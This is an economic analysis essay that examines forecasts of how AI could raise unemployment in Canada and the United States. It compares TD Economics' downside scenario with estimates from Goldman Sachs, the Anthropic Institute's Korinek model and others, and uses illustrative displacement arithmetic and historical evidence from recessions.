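One percentage point of unemployment is 1% of the labour force. Statistics Canada counted 21,124,000 employed people in November 2026. With 6.4% of the labour force unemployed, the other 93.6% had jobs, so the whole labour force was

21,124,000 ÷ 0.936 ≈ 22.6 million.

Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which compiles official figures, lists 6.9 million unemployed people in the United States and an unemployment rate of 4.0%. This implies a labour force of roughly 170 million.

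| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed in November 2026 | 1.4 million (6.4%) | 6.9 million (4.0%) |
| Added by 0.7 points | 158,000 | 1.2 million |
| Added by 1.4 points | 316,000 | 2.4 million |
| Resulting rate | 7.1% to 7.8% | 4.7% to 5.4% |

In the 2008–09 recession, the US unemployment rate doubled from 5% to 10%, and Canada's rose by roughly 2.5 points. The top of TD's range is less than a third of the US increase and a little over half of the Canadian one. It is close to the two-year rise of about 1.5 points that TD Economics reported for Canada in January 2026.

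The rise in TD's scenario would also be slower, at about 0.02 points a month if the 1.4 points were spread evenly over five years. Canada's unemployment rate fell by 0.3 points in November 2026 alone, so an AI effect of this size could build for years before anyone could detect it in the monthly figures.

### Displacement and time out of work

The number of people in a queue equals the number who join each hour times the average wait in hours. Unemployment caused by displacement works in roughly the same way:

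added unemployment ≈ share of workers displaced per year × average years without work.

Suppose AI displaces 6% of workers over five years, or 1.2% a year. If they need 0.6 years (about seven months) on average to find new work, the unemployment rate rises by

1.2% × 0.6 = 0.72%, or about 0.7 percentage points.

If they need 1.2 years, it rises by about 1.4 points. This illustration reproduces TD's range, but it is not TD's method, and other inputs fit just as well. The table shows the added unemployment in percentage points.

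| Displaced over five years | 0.3 years without work | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 6% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 12% | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

A 0.7-point rise in the unemployment rate could mean that AI displaces 3% of workers and they take more than a year to find new jobs, or that it displaces 12% and they find new jobs within four months. In Canada, 3% is about 680,000 people and 12% is about 2.7 million. Either way, about 160,000 of them would be unemployed at any one time, so readers can't tell from TD's figure alone how many people would lose their jobs.

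The relation assumes that people lose their jobs at a steady rate. If the same 6% all lost their jobs within one year and each searched for 0.6 years, the unemployment rate would rise by 3.6 points instead of 0.7. If each searched for 1.2 years, nobody would have found work by the end of the year, and the rate would be six points higher. Searches would probably take longer if so many people with similar experience were looking at once, or if the economy were in a downturn.

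"Years without work" also has to include the extra time that people AI didn't displace spend unemployed. A claims clerk with 15 years' experience who loses her job to AI may find one at a competitor in a month, but she may take the opening that a graduate would have got. If the graduate then searches for an extra six months, AI has added seven months of unemployment in total.

The unemployment rate can rise even if layoffs don't. Suppose 16% of the labour force becomes unemployed in a normal year, by losing a job, quitting or starting to look for a first one, and the average search lasts 0.4 years (21 weeks). These numbers are invented, but they multiply to 6.4%, Canada's current rate. If AI slowed hiring enough to lengthen the average search by 2.3 weeks, the rate would rise by 0.7 percentage points, and an extra 4.6 weeks would raise it by 1.4 points. TD's downside scenario could therefore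 come true entirely through slower hiring. Slower hiring is also the clearest sign of AI's effect in American payroll data so far.

### What would reduce the effect

Cheaper services can raise demand, but often not enough to save the jobs. Suppose AI lets a car insurer serve each customer with 30% less labour, and labour makes up 40% of its costs. If the insurer passes on the whole saving, its prices fall by about 12%. To keep its staff busy, it would have to sell 43% more policies (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). That is very unlikely, because most people who need car insurance already have it.

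But the customers now have money left over, and if they spend it on restaurant meals or a new kitchen, they create work for cooks and carpenters. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, makes a general argument of this kind in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. It calls the fear of mass unemployment an example of the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work. Any forecast that simply subtracts automated jobs from today's total does commit this fallacy. Still, unlimited human wants guarantee only that there will be more work, not that people will do it instead of AI or that a clerk can start on it within seven months.

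AI also creates some jobs directly. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that US manufacturing added 13,000 jobs in November, helped by investment in AI. Few displaced office workers could move straight into such jobs, and some of the jobs will last only as long as the investment boom.

Retirement could absorb a larger share, at least in Canada. About 25,500 Canadians retire each month, up from around 14,000 two decades ago, according to figures from the bank RBC in HCAMag's *Canada’s labour market woes could deepen*. That is 306,000 a year, more than the 271,000 workers (1.2% of the labour force) whom AI displaces each year in the illustration.

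The comparison is too favourable, because people retire from every occupation. The exposed jobs with low complementarity make up roughly 30% of Canadian employment. If their workers retire at the average rate, about 92,000 leave each year, and employers can leave those positions unfilled. The remaining 179,000 or so retirements are from other jobs, so a displaced clerk would have to replace a retiring nurse or electrician, which may take years of training. Young people, who normally fill many of these vacancies, would also face more competition.

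Canada will probably have fewer newcomers competing for job openings than in recent years. RBC Economics attributes weak job growth in 2026 largely to retirements and to slow population growth caused by low immigration. Both make it easier for displaced workers to find jobs, although slow population growth also holds down consumer spending.

Governments and central banks would probably respond too. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, expects looser monetary and fiscal policy if AI lowers inflation and weakens the labour market. Lower interest rates would encourage spending and hiring elsewhere in the economy. But lower inflation had yet to arrive in the US by the autumn of 2026, when prices were rising at about 3.7% a year, and the American government has less room to borrow than it once did. *Technology, inequality and the quiet return of financial repression* (Craig and Hebner, 2026)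 reports that federal debt held by the public rose from about 35% of GDP in 2007 to over 95%.

### What the unemployment rate misses

If a third of the displaced workers in the illustration immediately stopped looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.7, even though those workers would be worse off.

The November figures show how much a shrinking labour force can lower the unemployment rate. Canada's rate fell from 6.7% to 6.4%, or roughly 70,000 fewer unemployed people, but employment rose by only 24,000. Statistics Canada attributes this to fewer people searching for work. The US rate fell to 4.0% even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by 178,000. Rainey reports that it shrank by 1 million over the year. If all those people had stayed and looked for work without success, the US rate would have been about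 4.6%. The difference of 0.6 percentage points is nearly as large as the low end of TD's range.

Most of the people who left the labour force probably had reasons unrelated to AI. TD Economics' *US Labor Market Equilibrium* finds that ageing and lower immigration have slowed the growth of the labour force, so the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. If the labour force shrinks by 1 million a year, employment can fall by 960,000 while the unemployment rate stays at 4%. AI could account for some of that loss without raising the rate.

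A cut in hours doesn't raise the unemployment rate either. If AI leaves ten clerks with 16 hours of work a week each, the insurer can keep four clerks full-time and lay off six, or keep all ten part-time. The clerks lose the same total pay in both cases, but only the layoffs add to unemployment.

Lower pay is probably the most important thing the unemployment rate leaves out, since most people can't afford to search for long. A clerk who used to earn $65,000 and now earns $45,000 in a shop counts as employed. According to *Is AI going to lead to mass unemployment and increasing inequality?* from the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, British researchers found that the extra pay for tasks exposed to AI fell by 12% between 2017 and 2024. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't explain all of the decline. The institute concludes that AI has so far led to lost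 employment and wage growth, but not mass displacement.

The overall unemployment rate can also hide a crisis in one group. In November, 13.4% of Canadians aged 15 to 24 in the labour force were unemployed, compared with 5% to 5.5% of older people. These rates imply that young people make up just under a seventh of the labour force. If all of TD's increase fell on them, their unemployment rate would rise by 5 to 10 points, to between 18% and 24%. That is an extreme case, but the American payroll data suggest that most of the increase would fall on young workers.

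### TD Asset Management's objection

The relation between displacement and unemployment depends on a weak assumption, that displaced workers will find new jobs within a reasonable time. TD Asset Management, another arm of the same bank, questions that assumption in its four-part 2026 series. In the most pessimistic part, *The First Revolution That Thinks For Itself*, Mossounov (2026) accepts that earlier revolutions eventually created more work than they destroyed but argues that they had advantages that no longer exist. He compares the economy to a climbing plane, because patterns that hold between 1,000 and 10,000 metres don't hold at every altitude.

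One of those advantages was education. A subsistence farmer could learn factory work and become far more productive, whereas today's workforce is already highly educated and has no obvious next step up. This is a good reason to doubt that retraining will get clerks better jobs. But they can also take jobs at a similar or lower level that AI does poorly, such as care or construction work. Lower pay is therefore a more likely result than lasting unemployment.

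Another was unmet need. Mossounov describes the West as "fully consumerized", with basic needs already "over-serviced", so new kinds of necessary work are harder to create. This is the least convincing part of his case. Many people still want more health care, child care and housing than they can get. American health care added 17,000 jobs in November while total employment fell. The more serious question is whether households and governments can pay for more of these services.

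Mossounov also points out that past automation took place while the labour force was expanding. A growing labour force brings more customers, but also more people who need jobs. More Canadians are now retiring and fewer immigrants are arriving, which probably makes it easier to reabsorb displaced workers than it was in the past.

Mossounov's central claim is harder to answer. Earlier machines replaced some abilities and left people free to use others, but AI may also be able to do the new cognitive work that displaced people would move into. Then each new task would create demand for AI but little for clerks. His claim depends on the technologists being right about AI, and he says catastrophe is not inevitable.

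The rise in unemployment depends heavily on how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. To push US unemployment from 4% to the 20% that Amodei warned of, AI would have to displace about 13% of workers a year, or two-thirds of the workforce in five years, if each found a new job after 1.2 years. If displaced workers kept searching and never found work, AI would need to displace only 16% in total. The 6% displacement in the illustration would then raise the unemployment rate by six percentage points instead of 0.7 to 1.4.

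Mossounov and his colleagues don't model such an outcome. The 20% comes from an interview Amodei gave in May 2025. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, the head of economics at Amodei's company, has since written that he sees no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. The headline goes too far, because the 20% is a warning about later years, and a lack of damage by July 2026 leaves it unconfirmed but doesn't refute it.

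TD Asset Management doesn't have a single view either. In the second part of the series, *AI, Hype, and the Long Road to Real Profits*, Hebner (2026) argues that automation is slow, partly because the last stretch to dependable performance often takes the longest, and that AI tends to complement workers before it replaces them. This is close to the TD report's position. Mossounov and Hebner could both be right if AI eventually replaces most office work but takes decades to do so. In that case, Mossounov's argument would have little bearing on the early 2030s.

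In *AI — Solution or Multiplier of Long-Term Sustainability Risks?*, Shokeen and Cheung (2026) see the main risk as companies adopting AI faster than workers can retrain or move. They think it is impossible to forecast unemployment precisely. They also worry that AI will remove the entry-level jobs in which people learn a profession.

That worry applies to experienced workers too. A claims clerk who retrains as a bookkeeper at 45 has to start as a junior, and hiring seems to have weakened most for junior office jobs. The clerk could then struggle to find work even if there were plenty of jobs for experienced bookkeepers. Shokeen and Cheung suggest that companies could put part of their gains from AI into a trust for current and former employees. This would help displaced workers pay their bills, though it wouldn't shorten their job search.

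### Bank tellers and the case from history

Bank machines are the favourite example of people who expect AI to create as many jobs as it destroys. The machines took over the teller's main task, handing out cash. The economist James Bessen found that the number of tellers at an average urban branch in the United States fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in cities. By those figures, the number of urban tellers changed by a factor of

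(13 ÷ 20) × 1.43 ≈ 0.93.

The new branches offset most of the loss, so the number of tellers fell by 7% instead of 35%. The remaining tellers spent more of their time advising customers and selling loans and credit cards. Banks opened the new branches partly because branches had become cheaper, and partly because the United States relaxed its limits on banking across state lines in the 1990s.

But once customers could bank on their phones, many no longer needed a branch, and teller employment fell substantially in the 2010s. Cash machines had taken over one task within the branch, whereas banking apps removed most reasons to visit. In *Vanguard Chief Economist*, Schickling (2026), an economist at the investment company Vanguard, places AI closer to the cash machine than to the app. This fits the evidence that most companies still use AI to assist with tasks. However, an AI agent that settles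 an ordinary claim from start to finish is more like the app.

The decline of bank tellers didn't cause mass unemployment. Tellers were a tiny part of the labour force, their numbers fell over many years, and a former teller could apply for office jobs in insurance, health care or government. AI could affect many of those occupations at the same time, and the teller example is weak evidence about what would happen then. If claims clerks, payroll clerks and customer service representatives all lose work within a few years, each group will have fewer of the others' jobs to move into.

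Broader history does include changes on that scale, such as most workers leaving farming. Jerome Powell, while chair of the US Federal Reserve, said that past transitions destroyed jobs and created others, and that there were eventually enough for everyone. He added that "this may be different", according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. Even if it isn't, enough new jobs could take decades to appear, while a displaced clerk's savings may last six months. History is good evidence against permanent mass unemployment, but much weaker evidence about how long displaced workers would search for work.

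Until the early 2030s, the historical case is still stronger than Mossounov's, because AI can't yet do most jobs from start to finish, physical and face-to-face work remains open to people, and Canada's workforce is ageing. A rise of 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points is therefore a reasonable estimate for a moderately bad outcome, but it isn't an upper limit. If AI learned to do most new office tasks as soon as employers created them, the average job search could last years instead of months, and the same number of lost jobs would raise unemployment several times as much.

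## Why a recession could speed up AI job losses

Billy-Ochieng’ warned in her June study that a recession could compress a decade of AI job losses into two or three years. She doubts that AI will cause a recession in Canada, but she worries that one starting for some other reason could push companies to automate. American history mostly supports her, but researchers haven't found the same pattern in other rich countries.

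### From weak demand to permanent job losses

Weak demand makes it cheaper to reorganise work. Suppose a car insurer needs 1,000 hours of its clerks' time to test an AI agent and learn a new claims process. In a busy year, it has to make up those hours with overtime, which at $60 an hour comes to $60,000. In a slump, people drive less and file fewer claims. If that leaves ten clerks with four idle hours each a week, the insurer can find the 1,000 hours within six months without paying overtime. Its managers are also thinking less about growth and more about costs.

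Companies then redesign jobs around the technology. Billy-Ochieng’ gives the pandemic as an example of how quickly this can happen. Businesses had to find new ways to deliver goods and services, and industries with traditionally low productivity led the change.

When demand recovers, the old jobs don't come back. The insurer uses its AI agent to handle the additional claims, and the few people it hires do work that complements the agent. A clerk who lost her job in the slump may wait months for her old employer to call her back while her skills become outdated.

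A recession can also remove the budget slack that protects jobs in good times. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the political writer Richard Hanania, who listed eight reasons a middle manager might keep employees whose reports AI can already write. They include having people to boss around and someone to share the blame. Hanania uses these reasons to explain why AI has changed so little, but a manager who has to cut a fifth of the budget will find such employees hard to keep.

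A recession could also slow AI adoption, because companies short of cash postpone investment. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, found that the use of computing and communications equipment falls in recessions, as does the use of other capital. This is a good reason to expect fewer expensive, custom-built AI systems in a slump. It applies less to an AI agent that an insurer pays for by use, especially if the supplier has already connected it to the insurer's claims software.

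### How Canada's cushion could prolong joblessness

In past recessions, the US unemployment rate rose on average to about 1.7 times its starting level within a year. Canada's rose to only about 1.5 times its starting level but fell more slowly, and after 28 months it was still higher than the US rate relative to where each began. Even without AI job losses, a typical recession would raise Canada's rate from November's 6.4% to about 9.6%. That increase of 3.2 percentage points is more than twice the top of the range in TD's downside scenario.

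Billy-Ochieng' attributes the difference between the United States and Canada to institutions. Most American employers can dismiss people at any time for any lawful reason, while Canadian workers have stronger protection. About 29% of Canadian workers belonged to unions in 2025, compared with 10% in the United States. In an ordinary recession, stronger protection helps both workers and employers. An insurer, for example, still has its trained clerks when claims pick up again.

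If AI has taken over a clerk's work for good, keeping her on only delays her move to an employer that needs her. By the time she starts looking, other people may have filled the best openings. Billy-Ochieng’ worries that such delays would lengthen unemployment and hold back productivity.

But a delay has benefits too. The clerk draws a salary for longer and can look for work while she still has a job. Protection also spreads out layoffs, so fewer people lose their jobs each year and compete for the same openings, though it may lengthen their searches. Either effect could be larger, so it isn't clear that Canada's protection would raise unemployment overall.

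### Routine jobs in past recessions

Billy-Ochieng’ writes that "international evidence" shows many routine jobs lost in recessions don't return. The paper in her end notes, though, by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, is about the United States. They link the long decline of middle-skill routine jobs to "jobless recoveries", in which output recovers but employment barely grows. On their account, recessions permanently destroy routine jobs, and the people who held them take a long time to move into other occupations. US employment used to grow by a little over 5% in the two years after a recession, but after recessions since 1990 it has grown by just under 1%.

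Graetz and Michaels present the main challenge. Technology has replaced middle-skill workers in other rich countries too, so if it causes jobless recoveries, those countries should also have them. The two economists tested this by comparing recoveries before and after the mid-1980s, using data on 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011 and on 28 industries in each country.

Graetz and Michaels's American results agree with Jaimovich and Siu's. But across the 17 countries, employment did not recover significantly more slowly after 1985, even though GDP did. Nor did jobs recover more slowly than before in industries with a lot of routine work or in those more exposed to robots. Graetz and Michaels conclude that technology isn't causing jobless recoveries outside the United States.

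Graetz and Michaels mention the decline of American unions as one alternative explanation, since it may have made it easier to replace workers during recessions. If that is right, it weakens Billy-Ochieng's argument about Canada, where higher union membership could prevent some of the permanent losses she fears.

The challenge isn't decisive, partly because Graetz and Michaels had to use annual data, which blur the timing of recessions. They also found some evidence that employment in industries with a lot of computing equipment recovered more slowly in the first year after recent recessions, though not in the second. Their data end in 2011, long before software could settle an insurance claim.

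Job advertisements provide more direct evidence that recessions change how companies work. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn used a database of nearly all online US job postings before and after the 2008 financial crisis. They compared metropolitan areas that the recession hit hard with areas it hit less hard.

Employers in the harder-hit areas raised their skill requirements more, and the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015. The difference was largest in routine cognitive occupations, the kind of office work that AI now does best. Areas and companies that raised their requirements also tended to invest more in equipment. In an earlier version of the paper, Hershbein and Kahn (2016) reported that the change came partly from existing companies and partly from newer companies replacing older ones.

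Employers can also be choosier when many people need work, which probably explains part of the initial increase in job requirements. An insurer with 200 applicants for a clerk's job might ask for a degree just to shorten the pile. But a surplus of applicants doesn't easily explain why requirements stayed high for years after the recession, or why Hershbein and Kahn found that wages in routine cognitive occupations grew relative to others. Their comparison still can't show how many jobs companies eliminated nationally, because an advertisement describes the person an employer wants to hire, not the people it let go.

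Hershbein and Kahn also point out that changes concentrated in recessions are harder on workers because many people's skills lose value at once, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* If the same changes came gradually, far fewer people would need retraining at any one time.

### How Goldman Sachs reached 9%

The most detailed attempt to apply this history to AI is a note published on 22 October 2026 by Joseph Briggs, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. He estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, and that the losses would probably speed up in a downturn (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

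Briggs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15% in the United States and other developed economies. He then asks how many jobs past technologies eliminated for each 1% they added to productivity. A Chinese account of the note, Zhao Ying's *5年消失25%岗位* ("25% of jobs gone in five years"), gives the results. Each 1% gain increased job losses by a cumulative 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points and reduced hiring by about 0.2 points. With the higher figure for job losses, a 15% gain means

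15 × 0.6 = 9% of workers displaced,

plus a drag on employment from slower hiring of

15 × 0.2 = 3%.

The lower figure would give 7.5% displaced. The productivity assumption matters more, since a 5% gain would displace no more than 3%.

In August 2025, Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong had estimated displacement at 6% to 7%, using the same 15%. The new method counts everyone who loses a job to automation, not just those who become unemployed, according to the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact*. This matters because the unemployment rate rose by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points for each 1% gain, and the effect faded after about two years.

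On a Goldman Sachs podcast in mid-2026, Briggs said that displacing 9% of workers over ten years would affect about 15 million Americans. He expected unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any given year. That is plausible if the losses are steady, because 0.9% of workers losing their jobs each year and taking an average of 0.6 years to find new ones would add only about 0.5 points to the unemployment rate.

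Briggs also expects new jobs to absorb all the displaced workers eventually. The United States creates about 30 million jobs a year and loses about 29 million. Creating jobs 5% faster would add 1.5 million a year, or 15 million over the decade, enough to match the jobs lost to AI. But a former claims clerk may not qualify for the new jobs or live near them.

The outcome is much worse if the losses are concentrated in a short period. If half of the 9% falls within a two-year recession, 2.25% of workers would lose their jobs to AI each year. If few companies are hiring and displaced workers need 1.2 years to find a job, AI would add about 2.7 points to the unemployment rate by the end of the recession, on top of the ordinary increase. That is nearly twice the top of TD's range. These inputs are invented, but they show that Goldman's total could produce a mild or a severe problem, depending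 on timing.

Briggs has several reasons to think a recession could speed up AI job losses. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, has held steady in good times but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and it never recovered. He also found that each 1% productivity gain added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more to unemployment when overall unemployment was rising than at other times.

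His third piece of evidence concerns 25 occupations that technology disrupted, including data entry workers, payroll clerks, bank tellers and insurance underwriters. Employment in them fell by an average of 25% in five years, and by nearly 60% among photo processors. Employment fell by another 4% for every percentage point that the national unemployment rate rose. In a recession like Canada's in 2008–09, when unemployment rose by about 2.5 points, the average loss would be roughly 35% instead of 25%.

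The permanent drops in routine work are the strongest part of this case. The 25 occupations are weaker evidence because Briggs picked those that technology hit hardest, so the 25% is closer to a worst case than to a forecast for office work in general. Some of the extra 4% would have happened without automation, since shipping clerks and dockworkers, both on the list, lose work in any recession because companies ship fewer goods.

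Past automation also mainly raised the rate at which people left or lost their jobs, while AI's clearest effect so far has been on hiring. In 19 of the 25 occupations, that rate rose after the technology arrived, by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year. Hiring rates fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. Either AI is different, or most of the layoffs are still to come, as Briggs believes. Companies have attributed few layoffs to AI so far. Goldman counted about 1,200 in October and 208,000 since May 2023 (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). That averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off about 1.6 million people in a typical month.

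A shift from slow hiring, which mainly hurts young people, to layoffs would change who is harmed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that displaced workers aged 35 and over are hurt most. Finding a job takes about five weeks longer, and the new job is often exposed to AI too. According to Fortune (2026), another Goldman study, using four decades of data on individuals, found that workers displaced by technology can take most of a decade to recover. Recent college graduates may cope best.

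It is hard to judge from the data so far whether AI will raise productivity by 15%, which would be about 1.4% a year over ten years. Eric Basmajian of EPB Research found that output per worker in the three American industries that use AI most has grown by about 5% a year since the end of 2022, up from a trend of 2.2%, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). These industries produce about a quarter of private output, so their extra growth adds roughly 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth across the private economy. That is half of Goldman's pace even if AI caused all of it, which is unlikely because the acceleration began before today's agents existed. In Canada, the productivity gain is barely noticeable.

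### The economy in late 2026

Neither Canada's job market nor that of the United States showed signs of recession at the end of 2026. Canada's unemployment rate was falling, and new US claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. But the US hiring rate was only 3.4% a month, so anyone who lost a job could face a long search. The Bank of Canada raised its policy rate a quarter point to 2.50% in October, which TD Economics described as insurance against inflation. Goldman expected the US economy to grow by 2.4% in 2027 without a recession, and it expected AI displacement to have a larger effect only in later years.

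A collapse in AI investment could cause the downturn. In the three months before Briggs's October note, the industries most exposed to AI fell about 10,000 jobs short of their usual growth, and hiring for AI-related construction roughly made up for it. A collapse would end that hiring. It might also slow the development of better models, but existing ones would still work, and insurers under pressure to cut costs would still have a reason to use them.

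### Retraining or keeping the job

Governments often help employers keep their staff during recessions, for example by subsidising wages or supporting work-sharing, in which employees work fewer hours to avoid layoffs. Billy-Ochieng’ argues that this is the wrong approach when technology has permanently reduced the need for certain work. She would rather governments paid for flexible, affordable retraining in skills employers want.

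The difficulty is that nobody knows during a recession which jobs will return. Suppose a subsidy keeps a claims clerk employed for six months. If her job survives, the subsidy spares her a seven-month search. If it doesn't, she starts the same search six months late. Measured in months, the subsidy is worthwhile if

chance that the job survives × 7 > chance that it doesn't × 6,

which requires at least a 46% chance of survival. For a subsidy that lasts a year, the figure is 63%. This is a little unfair to subsidies, since the clerk draws a wage during the delay, but it shows why short ones are a better bet when the future of a job is uncertain.

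Billy-Ochieng’ similarly argues that pandemic support slowed workers' moves out of shrinking kinds of work when governments kept it too long or applied it too broadly. She cites the OECD, a research organisation of mostly rich countries, but the assessment in her end notes dates from July 2020, only a few months into the pandemic. That was too early to measure what happened when support lasted too long.

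Her evidence that people need help to change careers is better. Statistics Canada found that only about a quarter of displaced workers who had not found a job within a year had done at least one of the following: gone back to school, registered for an apprenticeship, moved to another region or started a business. The share stayed between about 23% and 28% from 2010 to 2014. Many people turn down training because they lack the money or time, or have family to care for. Evening courses, with some income support, would remove part of the problem.

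But low take-up doesn't show that retraining works. Billy-Ochieng' gives no figures on whether the quarter who tried something new did better than the rest, and some of the others may have sensibly decided that no available course would lead to a better job. A 60-year-old clerk, for example, may gain more from two more years in her old job than from a two-year diploma.

Workers will also find it harder than in past recessions to know what to train for. Billy-Ochieng' notes that in the financial crisis, the unemployment rate rose almost three times as much for Canadians without a high school diploma as for university graduates. Laid-off workers with a degree were also five percentage points more likely to find a new job in the short run. But people with a degree are the most exposed to AI, so education may offer less protection next time. She recommends judgement, communication and social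 skills, which AI is less likely to replace soon. A claims clerk could train to handle disputes, for example, but an insurer that has just automated its ordinary claims will need only a few people to do that.

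## How other forecasts compare with TD's

TD's downside scenario, in which unemployment rises by an extra 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points, is near the middle of the published range. Scotiabank's economists modelled a rise of about half TD's low figure, while other scenarios end with unemployment above 10%. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will take over and how soon.

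*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. They modelled the US economy under three rates of AI progress for the Anthropic Institute, a research group at Amodei's company. In Canada, Signal49 Research's *Going All In on Automation* (2026) explored what would happen if every industry adopted AI, robots and driverless vehicles as fast as is plausible. Amodei warned in May 2025 of 10–20% unemployment. Citrini Research, which sells analysis to investors, imagined US unemployment of 10.2% in 2028.

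| Forecast | Published | Country | Horizon | Effect | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD Economics, downside | Oct. 2026 | Not reported | Early 2030s | 0.7 to 1.4 points more unemployment | Scenario |
| Lalonde and colleagues (Scotiabank), labour disruption | June 2026 | Canada and US | To 2032 | 0.3 to 0.4 points more | Scenario |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest change | Sept. 2026 | US | Start of 2030 | 0.1 points more | Scenario |
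| The same, substantial change | Sept. 2026 | US | Start of 2030 | 0.8 points more | Scenario |
| The same, extreme change | Sept. 2026 | US | Start of 2030 | 8.1 points more | Scenario |
| Signal49 Research | June 2026 | Canada | Peak in 2033 | 4.5 points more | Stress test |
| Goldman Sachs | Oct. 2026 | US | Ten years | Up to 9% of workers displaced | Prediction |
| Amodei | May 2025 | US | One to five years | A rate of 10% to 20% | Warning |
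| Citrini Research | Feb. 2026 | US | June 2028 | A rate of 10.2% | Scenario |

Only Goldman's figure is an ordinary forecast. Amodei described what AI could do to unemployment, and most of the others worked out what would follow if certain assumptions held. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. A scenario in which unemployment rises by one percentage point doesn't contradict one in which it rises by eight, so comparing their assumptions is more useful than comparing their results.

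### The Anthropic Institute's model

Korinek and colleagues divide American workers into two groups. The first group, 62% of workers, is in cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office jobs. AI can take over the tasks in these occupations. Everyone else, from electricians to care workers, does work that AI doesn't affect directly.

The share of human work that disappears is roughly

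tasks within AI's reach × share of that work done with AI × share AI does without a worker × (1 − new human tasks per task automated).

In the extreme scenario, this comes to

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.27, or 27%.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI's work that needs no worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
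| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Human work lost** | 1% | 7% | 27% |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Each of the four factors is at most three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but multiplied together they make the loss 27 times as large. A forecaster who is slightly too cautious about each factor could therefore be far too cautious about the result. The multiplication also supports TD's point that a job apocalypse needs several things to happen at once. If adoption stayed at the modest scenario's 20% and the other three factors were at their extreme values, the loss would be 9% instead of 27%.

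In this model, people who lose their jobs when AI takes over 27% of human work eventually find others, because AI makes the economy richer and raises demand for the work that remains. Of every 100 hours people work now, about 62 are cognitive and 38 are not. AI takes over 27 of the cognitive hours, leaving 35. Once everyone has found a job again, cognitive occupations make up 48% of employment, down from 62%. About one worker in seven has to move, for example from an insurance office to a hospital ward or a building site.

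Unemployment depends on how quickly displaced workers can move from cognitive occupations into others. By the start of 2030 in the extreme scenario, cognitive occupations have shed workers equal to about 13% of the labour force. Other occupations have taken on about 5%, and the remaining 8% are out of work, on top of the usual 3.8% unemployment rate. In the substantial scenario, cognitive occupations have shed only about 2.3%, and roughly two-thirds of those people have found other work.

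The scenarios also differ in how hard it is to change occupation. Korinek and colleagues estimate from past job moves that looking for work in the other group is about 17% as effective as looking in one's own. A month of applying for care jobs is then about as effective for a clerk as five days is for an experienced care worker. They keep the 17% in the modest scenario but cut it to 8% in the substantial one and 4% in the extreme one, where the clerk's month is equivalent to about one day.

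These lower figures are judgements, because AI hasn't yet displaced enough people to measure. The argument for them is that many people would be looking for work at once, and that managers and professionals seldom leave cognitive work. Only 10% of managers and professionals who find a job after being unemployed take one outside the cognitive group. The share is 28% for sales and office workers, so the pessimistic assumption may be too harsh for claims clerks.

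### Lower pay or fewer jobs

The model also shows that the unemployment rate alone is a poor measure of the harm to workers. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive wages take about a year to close half of the gap to the level that would employ everyone. If wages adjusted at once, unemployment in the extreme scenario would be only 3.1%, but cognitive workers would earn 42% less than they would have without AI. A clerk who would have earned $65,000 would get about $37,500. If wages hardly fell, unemployment would reach 15.2%.

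In the substantial scenario, unemployment is 0.8 percentage points above normal, or 1.1 or 1.4 points if wages adjust more slowly. That is almost exactly TD's range. The match may be a coincidence, but the scenario suggests what a downside of TD's size could look like. By 2030, people would use AI for about an eighth of all work, the economy would be 8% larger than without AI, and employment in cognitive jobs would be 4% lower than in mid-2026.

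It may also be close to what ordinary Americans expect. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how long displaced workers would search for jobs, then ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 who answered every question. The median implied unemployment rate was 4.6%, the same as in the substantial scenario, and a quarter of respondents gave answers that implied about 6% or more. These results mean that many people would not find TD's bad outcome surprising. They aren't evidence that TD is too optimistic, because most respondents know little about labour markets.

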